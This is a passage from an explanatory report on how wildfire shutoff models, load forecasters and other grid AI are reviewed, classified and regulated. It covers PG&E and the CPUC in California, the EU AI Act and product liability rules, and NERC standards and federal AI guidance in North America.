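The state's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2025) wants the rules to go further. In June 2025, it recommended that utilities report the uncertainty in their models, give a range of risks instead of a single value, and compare several fire-spread models, including open-source ones. Comparing models would be particularly useful because California's large utilities had been converging on Technosylva's simulations. If those simulations are wrong about how some fires spread, several utilities could underestimate the same danger.

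### An independent review of PG&E's planning model

PG&E's Wildfire Distribution Risk Model ranks local power lines by their wildfire risk over a whole season. PG&E uses it to decide where to bury lines, strengthen poles or cut back trees. In March 2021, the company hired the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) to review a new version of the model.

*E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model* (Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2021) drew on PG&E's documents, interviews with its staff and extra tests that PG&E ran at E3's request. E3 checked this evidence but ran no tests of its own. PG&E paid for the review and saw a draft of the findings but did not edit the report.

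The 2021 model used maximum entropy, a regression method popular in ecology. It compares conditions at the places where fires started with conditions elsewhere, and assumes that a factor such as humidity makes no difference unless the data show otherwise. The method needs fewer than 100 parameters, which suits a small data set. PG&E had only 240 ignitions involving wires and 220 caused by vegetation, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

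PG&E tested the old and new models on 2019 ignitions, which it had kept out of training. The old model had an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. The new one scored 0.74 for ignitions involving wires and 0.64 for those caused by vegetation. Both scores are clear improvements, but 0.64 is still low.

E3 also asked whether PG&E should have trained the model on outages, which are far more common than ignitions. In a test on vegetation fires, the version trained on ignitions scored 0.684 and the version trained on outages scored 0.658. With about 220 ignitions, chance alone could move either score by about 0.03, so the difference only weakly supports PG&E's choice. The test held out a random quarter of the ignitions at a time instead of a later year, and leakage from this split may explain why the scores were higher than the 0.64 for 2019.

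Orans and colleagues warn that two models with the same AUC can differ greatly at the top of the ranking, which matters most because PG&E can at first treat only the riskiest few percent of its lines. If the scores of dangerous and safe places follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.74 that wrongly flags 5% of the safe places catches only about 23% of the ignitions.

E3 concluded that the model was fit for its narrow purpose but found several faults. PG&E had not tested maximum entropy against other common methods, such as neural networks. The model for wires had dropped several wind variables, probably because it used averages over long periods, which can hide the gust that brings down a line. E3 also found that the original documents did not support PG&E's modelling choices, though material the company supplied later did. PG&E had no formal record of how the model had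 changed its plans, so nobody could check whether better predictions had led to better decisions.

The largest gap in the review was that E3 did not validate Technosylva's simulations, because it thought only wildfire experts should do so. Estimates of a fire's consequences depended on those simulations and influenced the final risk scores more than anything else did.

### What PG&E changed

PG&E has since replaced the model twice. Its *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) describes a version that deals with some of E3's points.

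| E3's finding in 2021 | Version 4 |
|---|---|
| The model covered only ignitions involving vegetation or wires | It has 23 sub-models for causes such as squirrels, vehicles and failed transformers |
| It did not show which repair would prevent a fire | It predicts each kind of outage, then the chance that the outage starts a fire |
| The simulations left out firefighting | PG&E adjusts the results for firefighting and evacuation, and simulates 24 hours instead of 8 |
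| It treated the fire season as a single period | Unchanged |

PG&E had planned some of these changes before E3 finished its review. It still rates a few of the sub-models as poor, which is useful to disclose.

In version 4, 80% of the risk in high-threat areas is spread over 14,400 or 14,600 miles of line (the document gives both figures), up from 10,000 miles in version 3. Risk also shifted from the western Sierra Nevada towards the coastal mountains. PG&E attributes the wider spread mainly to the new estimates of consequences, a part of the model that E3 had barely examined in 2021.

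PG&E argues that work plans based on an earlier version do not become wrong when a new version appears. This is reasonable for a line that ranks high in both versions, but less convincing for one that only the old version ranked high. With a range of estimates, planners would have known that such a line's rank was uncertain. E3, which also reviewed version 4, praised PG&E's progress but recommended including uncertainty in the results and justifying the simplifications in the consequence model.

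### The shutoff models get less scrutiny

E3 excluded the shutoff model from its 2021 review but asked PG&E to explain how that model related to the planning model. The two still differ in important ways. PG&E's planning model simulates fires for 24 hours, but in January 2025 its shutoff tool still used eight.

The planning model also covers only June to November, so it leaves out the shutoffs of January 2025 and 17–18 May 2026. The latter was the first shutoff PG&E had initiated in May (PG&E, 2026). PG&E plans to extend its outage and ignition models to the full year.

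The destructive Los Angeles fires of January 2025 were also outside that season. In response, Energy Safety asked the state's advisory board whether utilities' models represent extreme fires adequately. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2026) replied in May 2026 that a key question is how utilities use the results, since operational models support immediate safety decisions and planning models support long-term investment. A good ranking of lines by seasonal risk can help PG&E choose which line to bury, but it doesn't show that the company will cut power to the right line on a particular afternoon.

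A reviewer of the shutoff models should instead test them on dangerous wind events from years that PG&E kept out of training and count, at each threshold, the fires caught, the fires missed and the customers cut off. PG&E's 30-year reconstruction would be a good starting point.

### Who answers for a needless shutoff

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, oversees shutoffs. After each one, the utility must file a report that gives the forecast and actual weather, the factors behind the decision, the alternatives it considered and how it compared the risks of cutting power and leaving it on. A 2021 CPUC decision, which followed an investigation of the 2019 shutoffs, required utilities to quantify both risks. It also stopped them from charging customers for sales lost during shutoffs until they improve how they conduct shutoffs.

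The CPUC has asked about the models. In August 2021 it asked PG&E how its thresholds had changed since the previous year, and PG&E (2021) replied that learned models of vegetation moisture already accounted for the drought. But the CPUC's best-known penalty was for poor communication, not a wrong forecast. It fined PG&E more than $100 million over the 2019 shutoffs because the company's website failed, its outage maps were inaccurate and it did not notify many customers, including some who depended on medical equipment.

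A utility's failure to warn customers is much easier to prove than a bad forecast. The CPUC can check whether a customer received a warning, but a shutoff that prevented nothing may still have been the right decision. To penalise a utility for its model, the CPUC would have to show that the estimated risk was unreasonable given what the utility knew, which would be easier with many events than with one. For example, if a utility estimated a 10% chance of damage for certain lines and they were damaged only 1% of the time, its estimates would be too high.

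Customers who sue over shutoffs have little chance in court. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), a customer sought $2.5 billion for everyone affected by the 2019 shutoffs, arguing that the shutoffs were necessary only because PG&E had neglected its grid. The California Supreme Court ruled that the lawsuit could not proceed because it would interfere with the CPUC's supervision of shutoffs. Texas similarly sends complaints about ERCOT's forecasts to its utility commission.

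### Who answers for a missed fire

If a line that a utility leaves on starts a fire, the utility usually has to pay for the property damage even if it did nothing wrong. California courts hold private utilities, as well as government bodies, liable under inverse condemnation, a doctrine that requires compensation when a public use damages private property. Owners have to show that the utility's equipment was a substantial cause of the damage, but not that the utility's model was bad. Claims for deaths and injuries generally require proof of fault.

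The quality of the model matters next when the utility tries to pass the cost on to its customers, which the CPUC allows only if the utility acted prudently. In 2017, for example, it refused to let SDG&E recover $379 million from customers for fires in 2007. Since 2019, a state wildfire fund has helped participating utilities pay claims. If the CPUC finds that a utility acted imprudently, the utility must repay the fund, usually up to a cap. A 2025 law added $18 billion to the money available, half from utilities' shareholders and half from customers.

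A utility needs an approved wildfire mitigation plan to get a safety certificate. If it has one, the CPUC presumes that it acted prudently unless someone raises serious doubt. Model documentation can therefore affect who pays billions of dollars. If a utility kept using a model after its own tests showed that the model missed most ignitions, someone could use those tests to raise that doubt. If the utility had validated the model, recorded the model's limits and followed its output, it would have a good defence even though a fire started.

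The Eaton Fire, one of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, shows how hard it can be to blame a model. The fire destroyed more than 9,000 buildings, and the US government sued Southern California Edison that September, alleging that its equipment had started the fire. Edison had cut power to some local lines but left nearby transmission lines on because, it said, the winds had not reached its threshold for them. One theory Edison investigated was that a disused line had picked up current from the live lines beside it. If so, a more accurate forecast of wind damage might not have helped, because the danger came from a line that most outage models would treat as carrying no current.

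A fire started by a line left on can bankrupt a utility, as PG&E's 2019 bankruptcy showed, while a needless shutoff costs it much less. Utilities therefore have a reason to cut power too readily, just as system operators have a reason to forecast too much load. That may be the right bias in a severe windstorm, but customers bear most of the harm. The CPUC could check for this bias by requiring utilities to publish the estimated probability for every line they considered, including those they left on, along with any damage that followed.

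## The European Union: why most energy forecasts fall outside the high-risk rules

The European Union has no rule written for a specific kind of energy model, whereas California requires its utilities to document and test their wildfire models. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in every industry and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. That class includes some AI used in electricity supply. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 exclude forecasts of demand and of grid imbalance, although the Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability.

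The high-risk duties for electricity do not start until 2 December 2027. New EU rules on compensation for defective software start on 9 December 2026, but they protect individuals, not companies.

### When AI in electricity supply is high-risk

A learned forecaster is an AI system under the Act. The Florence School of Regulation, in *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, notes that the Commission's examples of AI include systems that estimate energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and customers' behaviour. But the Act imposes few or no duties on most AI systems, so the duties that apply to a forecaster depend mainly on its risk class.

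Point 2 of the Act's Annex III makes an AI system high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity supply. A safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A load forecaster would usually not fulfil a safety function, because its purpose is to help schedule power plants. It might well meet the second part of the definition, since a large under-forecast can contribute to a blackout, which can kill people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment.

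For critical infrastructure, however, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) rely almost entirely on the first test. To be high-risk under the draft, a system has to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous situation, preventing or limiting damage, or supervising another safety system. AI that only informs, supports or optimises is not high-risk under the draft.

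The draft adds a condition about the user. Under a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, each member state identifies the organisations that its essential services depend on. The Commission interprets the AI Act's high-risk class as covering only systems used by one of these organisations. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* concludes that the same system is outside the class when any other company uses it. Some member states may keep the designations confidential, and the Commission does not expect a grid company to reveal its status to a vendor. The company can instead require a compliant product in its contract. If it doesn't, the vendor may not know that its forecasting system is being used in a high-risk setting.

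Whether a forecaster is high-risk depends heavily on its intended purpose, which the European Commission takes from the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. A forecaster sold to reduce the cost of dispatch is probably outside the high-risk class. The case for including it is much stronger if the vendor also promises in its brochure to prevent blackouts, and a disclaimer in the terms of service will not help if the rest of the marketing contradicts it. A grid company that gives a product a new, high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties.

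A system stays within a listed use even if a person makes the final decision. Splitting the system into parts does not remove it from that use either, because the Commission assesses parts together if they jointly influence a decision. A forecaster that feeds an AI tool for disconnecting customers could therefore be high-risk, even though the same forecaster on its own would not be.

### What the high-risk class would require

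The Florence School and Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) outline the main duties. The table applies them to a load forecaster.

| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Work out how a wrong forecast could cause harm and reduce the risk |
| Data governance | Provider | Show that the training and test data suit the purpose, and identify gaps such as a lack of cold spells |
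| Documentation and logs | Both | The provider records the design and tests; the deployer keeps the logs |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity | Provider | State the model's accuracy and protect it from attack |
| Human oversight | Both | The provider makes the forecast possible to override; the deployer assigns trained staff |
| Conformity and registration | Provider | Assess compliance and register the system before use |
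| Monitoring and incidents | Both | Track the forecasts in use and report serious incidents |

A grid company that builds its own forecaster would have both sets of duties. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These records would help an investigator after a failure, but they would be weaker evidence that the forecast was good. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure, unlike AEMO's test for self-forecasts. The provider of an AI system for electricity also assesses its own compliance, since only biometric systems, among the uses listed in Annex III, can need an outside assessor.

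Customers would gain little directly if these forecasts were classed as high-risk. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure. A household that lost power because of a model's output could not use the right to ask why.

Even when a forecasting model is not high-risk, the general duty on AI literacy applies. Employers must take measures to help their staff understand the AI they use, though they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A control room could sensibly teach dispatchers which weather conditions were missing from the model's training data.

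### What the draft puts in and leaves out

The draft's examples for electricity include several kinds of forecast and warning.

| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast used to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Assistant that predicts national, regional or local consumption | No | It has no direct safety function |
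| Forecast of grid imbalance, for example in 15-minute intervals | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |
| Warning of an impending outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
| Analysis of grid anomalies, for example to improve future operation | No | It only adds to the information people use |
| Detection of grid anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | None given |
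| Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard a site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Jones Day expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The Commission extended the original 23 June 2026 deadline for comments by a month. The Florence School expected the final version by the end of 2026. The examples above are from the May draft, and the Commission may change them.

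### The imbalance forecast

The Commission describes an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision. Planners and companies trading in the market use the forecasts. A malfunction could mislead both, cause poor dispatch, affect grid stability and so disrupt the electricity supply. The Commission nevertheless excludes the system from the high-risk rules because of the "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm".

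The Commission treats human supervision as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so supervision cannot be the reason most forecasts are excluded. The argument for excluding them has to rest on the number of steps between the forecast and the harm. But the anomaly detector that counts as high-risk also only supports decisions, since an operator has to read its output and act on it, just as a planner has to act on a forecast.

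The two anomaly detectors are also hard to tell apart. The excluded example covers tools that engineers use months later to improve the grid, which are clearly different from one that dispatchers watch during a disturbance. But it also covers detectors whose findings a human operator checks while running the grid, which is close to the description of the included detector.

A missed outage warning is more dangerous than a false one, because dispatchers who rely on the tool may not move load away from a failing line. The reason for excluding outage warnings, that a false warning does not create an outage, is therefore incomplete. In its chapter on regulated products, the European Commission counts false negatives, drift and late outputs as failures.

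The Commission accepts indirect harm in some of its examples from other industries. One is a system that forecasts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Another is a traffic control system, included partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and delay ambulances. A bad load forecast that leads to a patient's ventilator losing power causes harm about as indirectly as a bad traffic signal that leads to a patient arriving too late.

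The best defence of the Commission's position is that the grid has other protection against a bad forecast. Reserve covers ordinary forecast errors, dispatchers can buy emergency power, and automatic relays disconnect some customers before the whole grid collapses. Road users have much less protection when a traffic light shows green in both directions. The draft takes backups into account by including a test of whether they would prevent the harm.

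How good this defence is depends on whether the backup would work when the forecast is wrong. Suppose an operator sets reserve at 5% of forecast load and forecasts 92,000 MW when the actual load is 100,000 MW. It holds 4,600 MW of reserve instead of 5,000 MW. The bad forecast has shrunk the backup by only 400 MW, so the two are nearly independent, although the operator is still short by

$$100{,}000 - (92{,}000 + 4{,}600) = 3{,}400 \text{ MW}.$$

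If a learned model also decides how much reserve to hold, one fault can remove both the generation and the backup. Such a model should arguably be classed as high-risk, but the draft includes no example of one.

Another weakness of imbalance forecasts is that many companies may act on the same one, in which case their errors add up instead of partly cancelling out. The Commission mentions the forecasts' influence on market participants but does not consider that the participants might all err together.

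A model like those behind PG&E's shutoffs would be harder to classify. Its purpose is to prevent fires, which closely fits the Act's concept of a safety function. But the draft's test is whether a system protects the infrastructure, and a shutoff mainly protects people and houses from it. The model also only advises the person who decides, like the excluded outage warning. Still, it would be odd for the Act to cover a substation's cameras but not a model that helps decide whether a town loses power to prevent a fire.

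### The July 2026 amendments

The Commission published its draft before the EU had finished amending the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, which now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and similar purposes. These changes strengthen the argument that most demand forecasters have no safety function.

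Under the next paragraph, a system is a safety component despite that exclusion if its failure "would endanger health and safety". The test of consequences therefore remains, with more emphasis than before. This makes it harder for the Commission to judge electricity systems almost entirely by their purpose.

The Commission's draft applies the test of consequences to an optimiser in its chapter on regulated products. The example is AI that makes a household gas appliance more efficient. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. A lawyer could make the same argument about a load forecaster. However, a faulty burner can poison someone with nothing else going wrong, while a bad forecast usually causes harm only when reserve is short and, often, some plants have failed too. That difference is probably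 a good enough reply for most forecasters, but it is weaker for a small, isolated grid with little reserve and no neighbours to import from.

The Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 only once the system's design changes significantly. Routine retraining that the provider planned from the start would probably not count as a significant change, so the provider could replace all of a forecasting model's parameters many times without losing the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

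If a grid company turns an ordinary forecaster into a high-risk system, the regulation normally requires the original vendor to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and give access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not put the product to high-risk use. Cautious vendors will presumably add this restriction to their terms, and the grid company would then have to document a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

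National authorities still supervise AI systems used in electricity, even when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The EU's AI Office supervises many other systems whose maker also made the underlying model.

### How narrow should the class be?

Eurelectric, the association of the European electricity industry, wants the high-risk class limited to AI that directly affects safety components. It warns that the documentation and logging could make some projects uneconomic, delay new models and force companies to shut down useful algorithms for lack of staff.

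The concern is reasonable for forecasting, though an industry body has an obvious interest in lighter rules. Operators get much of their accuracy from blending many models and retraining them often. If every model needed its own risk file, a company that now runs eight might keep only two, and its forecasts could get worse. Companies in the market already pay imbalance charges for their errors, whatever model they used. Bayern Innovativ notes that EU rules on cybersecurity and resilience, energy law and technical safety requirements still apply.

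The argument for a wider high-risk class starts from the harm a failure can cause. *Being Accountable is Smart*, a 2024 paper, warns that incorrect decisions from AI-based grid services can lead to blackouts, and that depending too much on AI can leave people less able to step in. The Florence School reports that stakeholders and researchers often find the definition of a safety component too narrow, because it may leave out uses such as managing customers' demand.

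The Act's stated reasons partly support them. The Commission says critical infrastructure is on the high-risk list because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life, and a regional blackout does both. Imbalance charges are not a substitute for the high-risk rules, because they make a company pay for an error without requiring anyone to test the model beforehand. Germany had such charges in June 2019 and still ran short of power on three days that month.

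The Commission is probably right to exclude ordinary demand forecasts, which dispatchers blend with others and back up with reserve, but it has not given a good reason for excluding every forecast. A better test would be whether the grid could still avoid serious harm when the model made its worst errors. Providers would have to run a stress test to show this, which would be more informative than their marketing material.

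The Commission notes that buyers may ask for products that meet the high-risk requirements even when the law does not require it. A grid company could therefore ask for only the most useful parts, such as logs, version records and test results on extreme days, without waiting for the rules to change. Testing may also become easier, because in July 2026 the Commission proposed that grid operators set up a voluntary framework for sharing grid data, partly so that others can develop and test models on it.

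### Who pays when a forecast causes harm

The AI Act sets out what companies must do before a failure but gives victims no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped claimants in fault-based lawsuits by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output or failure.

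The proposal would have given people harmed by most energy forecasts weaker claims than people harmed by high-risk systems. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. For other AI, the court would have presumed a causal link only if it found the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which expressly covers software and AI and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers have to pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, though courts may presume some of this when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it.

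Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A self-employed baker could claim for damage to a laptop used both at home and at work, but not for damage to the bakery's oven.

This is why national law governs liability for damage to an electricity network. The network belongs to a company and serves only a professional purpose, so it falls outside the directive on both counts. The Florence School gives the example of AI meant to improve the grid that damages it instead, and notes that liability rules differ between countries. The usual justification is that companies can negotiate their contracts and buy insurance, while households cannot negotiate with software vendors they don't know about.

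### One blackout and three claims

Suppose a grid company buys a load forecaster in 2027. On a cold evening the forecast is 3,000 MW too low, reserves run out, and a region loses power for ten hours. A household loses €300 of frozen food and a €700 refrigerator, which a voltage surge destroys when the power returns. A factory loses €400,000 when metal hardens in its furnace and another €600,000 in lost output. The grid company has to replace a damaged transformer for €2 million. (The case and the amounts are invented.)

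The household can sue the forecaster's vendor under the Product Liability Directive. It does not have to show carelessness, and the vendor cannot reduce its liability to the household by blaming a dispatcher who also made a mistake. Proving a defect is harder, because the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and everyone expects a forecast to be wrong sometimes. A 3,000 MW error may not be a defect if it came from weather that no model had been trained on, but it probably would be if it came from a software fault that doubled a holiday adjustment, as happened at ERCOT.

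The vendor has another possible defence. The directive counts software as a product, even when it runs on the vendor's own servers, but does not count information as one. A vendor that sent the grid company only a table of numbers could argue that it supplied information. The household would reply that the numbers came from defective software, and it is unclear which argument a court would accept.

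The AI Act's classification also affects product liability claims. A court must presume a defect if the product failed to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A high-risk forecaster without proper testing might well fail such a requirement, but the high-risk requirements don't apply to an ordinary forecaster, so the household loses what could have been its easiest way to prove a defect.

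A customer may have a stronger claim against the grid company under national law. Germany's ordinance on low-voltage connections, for example, presumes that the grid company was at fault when an interruption damages a customer's property. It caps the payment at €5,000 per customer unless the fault was deliberate or grossly negligent. The grid company can rebut the presumption, and its best evidence would be records showing that it tested the forecaster properly and held a sensible reserve.

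The factory cannot use the directive, because it is a company and its furnace is professional property. It can sue the vendor for negligence under national law, but it has no contract with the vendor and would have to prove a duty, a careless mistake and a causal link. The withdrawn directive might have helped it prove the causal link. Its claim against the grid company depends on their contract, which may limit liability for outages. Some countries compensate lost output only when it results from physical damage, so the factory might have to separate the output it lost because the furnace was ruined from the output it would have lost anyway during ten hours without power.

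The grid company has a contract with the vendor, but a typical liability cap of one year's fees, say €300,000, would leave it to pay at least €1.7 million of the transformer's cost. Many national laws lift such caps for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, but an ordinary modelling mistake is neither. The vendor would also ask why the grid company relied on one forecast on such a cold evening. If the grid company has no good answer, it may recover less than the cap.

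## North America: reliability standards, federal guidance and state oversight

North American grid regulation focuses on the organisation that relies on a model, whereas the EU's AI Act focuses first on whether the model is a safety component. A system operator in the United States must balance its grid and plan for the next day whether its load forecast comes from a neural network, a vendor or an experienced dispatcher. The main standards on balancing, operational planning, real-time monitoring and cybersecurity do not require it to show that its forecasting model is accurate. Federal agencies recommend testing AI before use, but their advice is voluntary. Two states, Montana and New York, have recently added limited duties of their own.

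### Who has to register with NERC

In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards mandatory. The standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) apply to the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, which is roughly the high-voltage grid and the power plants connected to it.

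Each of these organisations registers with NERC for the functions it performs. System operators register as balancing authorities. Other functions include transmission operator, which runs high-voltage lines, and reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area. PJM is registered for all three. ERCOT is also registered, so it must meet the standards despite its immunity from lawsuits in Texas. Canadian provinces apply many of the same standards under their own laws.

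A company that only sells forecasting software or weather data does not fit any of NERC's registration categories, so NERC cannot audit or penalise it. The operator remains responsible for work it outsources. For example, transmission operators have to analyse the next day's conditions, and NERC's definition of this analysis lists load forecasts among its inputs. The definition allows an operator to obtain the analysis "through internal systems or through third-party services", but the operator is in violation if a vendor's analysis is missing or inadequate.

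Six regional bodies do most of the enforcement under NERC's supervision. They audit the main kinds of operator about every three years, investigate disturbances, and receive reports from companies that discover their own violations.

### Standards that need a forecast but do not test it

The table lists the standards that matter most for a forecasting model.

| Standard | What the operator must do | What this means for its forecast |
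|---|---|---|
| BAL-001 | Keep its imbalance within limits | A bad forecast is a violation only if the imbalance lasts too long |
| BAL-002 | Recover from the sudden loss of a large plant, normally within 15 minutes | The operator must have reserve, however it forecasts load |
| TOP-002 | Plan for the next day, including demand and reserve | The operator needs a forecast, but no accuracy level applies |
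| TOP-001 | Assess the state of the transmission system at least every 30 minutes | Measurements replace most of the forecast |
| TOP-010 | Check the quality of real-time data and analysis | The duty does not extend to the day-ahead load forecast |
| CIP-010 and CIP-013 | Control software changes and manage the security risks of suppliers | The tests concern security, not accuracy |

BAL-001 shows how far a standard can be from the forecast itself. The limit on an operator's imbalance depends on the frequency of the whole interconnected grid, which should be 60 hertz (Hz). When the frequency is low, the largest shortfall allowed in the eastern grid is

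$$\text{limit} = K \times \frac{0.054^2}{60 - f},$$

where $f$ is the actual frequency and $K$ is a constant that reflects the operator's size, in megawatts per hertz. If $K$ is 10,000 and the frequency is 59.99 Hz, the operator may be short by 2,916 MW. At 59.97 Hz the limit falls to 972 MW. The operator violates the standard only if it stays beyond the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes.

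Suppose a grid operator's load forecast is 3,000 MW too low, and its dispatchers start enough fast plants to cut the shortfall to 900 MW within 20 minutes. If the frequency never falls below 59.97 Hz, the operator has complied with the balancing standard. It makes sense to regulate the shortfall rather than the forecast, because only the shortfall affects other operators.

TOP-002 covers forecasting more directly. A balancing authority must have a next-day plan covering the plants it expects to run, exchanges with its neighbours, demand patterns and reserve. Since October 2024 it has also needed a process for extreme cold, including methods for making an hourly forecast five days ahead and choosing an adequate reserve margin. An auditor can check that these methods exist, but a balancing authority could still comply with a method that has never been tested on a cold holiday.

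TOP-010 contains the nearest thing to a validation rule. It requires a transmission operator to have criteria for judging the quality of its real-time analysis, a way to show staff the current quality, and actions to take when the quality is poor. A forecasting team needs much the same things for a load model, but the duty covers only the assessment of present conditions on the transmission system. Balancing authorities must check the quality of their real-time data, but not of the model that predicts tomorrow's load.

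NERC does require validation of other models. Under MOD-033, planners must compare their electrical model of the grid with its actual behaviour at least once every two years. Another planning standard, MOD-031, lets planners ask utilities how their forecast of peak load compared with the actual peak in the previous year, and whether they changed their methods afterwards. Utilities can therefore be made to explain an error, but the standard is meant for long-term planning, and a model that forecasts the annual peak well can still fail on many other days.

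Investigators may also lack the records they need. The standard on next-day planning generally requires operators to keep their analyses for only 90 days, and it does not require them to keep the version of the model that produced each analysis. Ninety days is enough for an investigation that begins promptly, but an auditor who arrives two years later may find no record of how the model performed on a particular morning.

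### Cybersecurity rules and retrained models

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover a grid operator's most important computers. Whether they also cover the equipment running a forecasting model depends largely on whether its failure or misuse would harm the operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A model that forecasts load for the next five minutes and feeds the dispatch software could meet this test. A day-ahead model's errors can be more expensive, but it probably would not meet the test because staff have hours to correct them. The standards may still apply to it if it runs on the same protected network as the operator's most important computers.

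For covered systems, CIP-010 requires the operator to record which software it has installed, authorise changes and check that they do not weaken security. The most important control centres must normally test a change before putting it into service. Because these tests check security, they could easily pass an upgrade that makes the forecast wrong, such as ERCOT's in December 2022, which counted the effect of Christmas twice.

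It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a change under the standard, which was designed around software versions and security patches. ERCOT retrains some of its models every morning, which can change all of their parameters without changing the installed program. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* points out more broadly that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for self-learning or frequently updated systems. This gap is real, although HSI sells compliance training and has an interest in finding gaps.

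CIP-013 requires operators to plan for the security risks of what they buy, including how vendors will tell them about incidents and known vulnerabilities. Auditors check whether the operator followed its plan, but the requirement to carry out the plan does not cover the terms of the operator's contracts or the vendor's performance. If a vendor discovers that its load model fails below 10°F, the standard does not require the vendor to tell anyone, because a bad forecast is not a security vulnerability.

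### Penalties

The maximum penalty in 2025 was $1,584,648 per violation per day. Actual penalties depend on how much risk the violation posed, how badly the company missed the requirement, and whether it reported the problem itself. Many minor violations end without a payment.

An operator that went ten days without a proper next-day plan could in theory owe almost $16 million. By comparison, generators owed about $1.2 billion under PJM's market rules after the settlement over Winter Storm Elliott. The operator may not bear the penalty itself, because FERC lets operators without shareholders ask, case by case, to recover penalties from their members.

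No well-known NERC penalty has been based on an inaccurate load, wind or solar forecast. The closest case is the blackout of 8 September 2011, when the loss of one transmission line led to about 2.7 million customers losing power in Arizona, California and Mexico. The Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in the affected part of southern California, had software that simulated what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. FERC and NERC's inquiry found that the software had already shown that losing one of two transformers would overload the other, but the dispatcher was not watching the results.

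The district agreed in 2014 to a $12 million penalty for failures of planning and monitoring, and could spend $9 million of it on improving reliability. The tool's output was correct, so the case shows that an operator has to use the tools it has. It gives little guidance on what happens when an operator watches a tool closely and the tool is wrong. Such an operator would presumably argue, as PJM did after Elliott, that it acted reasonably on the information it had.

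NERC can penalize a company even if no blackout has occurred, because its standards specify the precautions a company must take. In 2019, a company that news reports identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. The violations concerned the company's controls and procedures.

### What federal agencies recommend

NERC has addressed machine learning through non-binding advice. In 2024 the Department of Energy asked how AI could improve the reliability, security, operation and planning of the grid, and NERC responded in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*. In November 2024 it then published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, with recommendations on trust, validation, human oversight and fallback. Because the white paper is not binding, an auditor cannot find an operator in violation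 just for ignoring it.

The more detailed federal advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It "encourages" owners of critical infrastructure to follow four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail.

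The guidance covers machine-learned predictions that support operators' decisions, which clearly includes forecasts. Companies may also apply it to traditional statistical models, which avoids the argument over whether a regression counts as machine learning.

CISA recommends that a company test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in live operation. For a load forecaster, these stages could be a back-test, shadow running and a limited period in which dispatchers use its forecasts alongside the old ones. CISA says the company should move to live operation only after "sufficient testing" but does not define "sufficient", so the company has to choose the length of the trial and the size of error it will accept.

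The advice on fallback is more useful. Companies should set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and their emergency procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. Under this approach, ERCOT would have set its trigger for switching to the backup before December 2022. A fallback without AI, such as a regression that nobody has maintained for years, can also be poor, so it needs the same testing as the AI.

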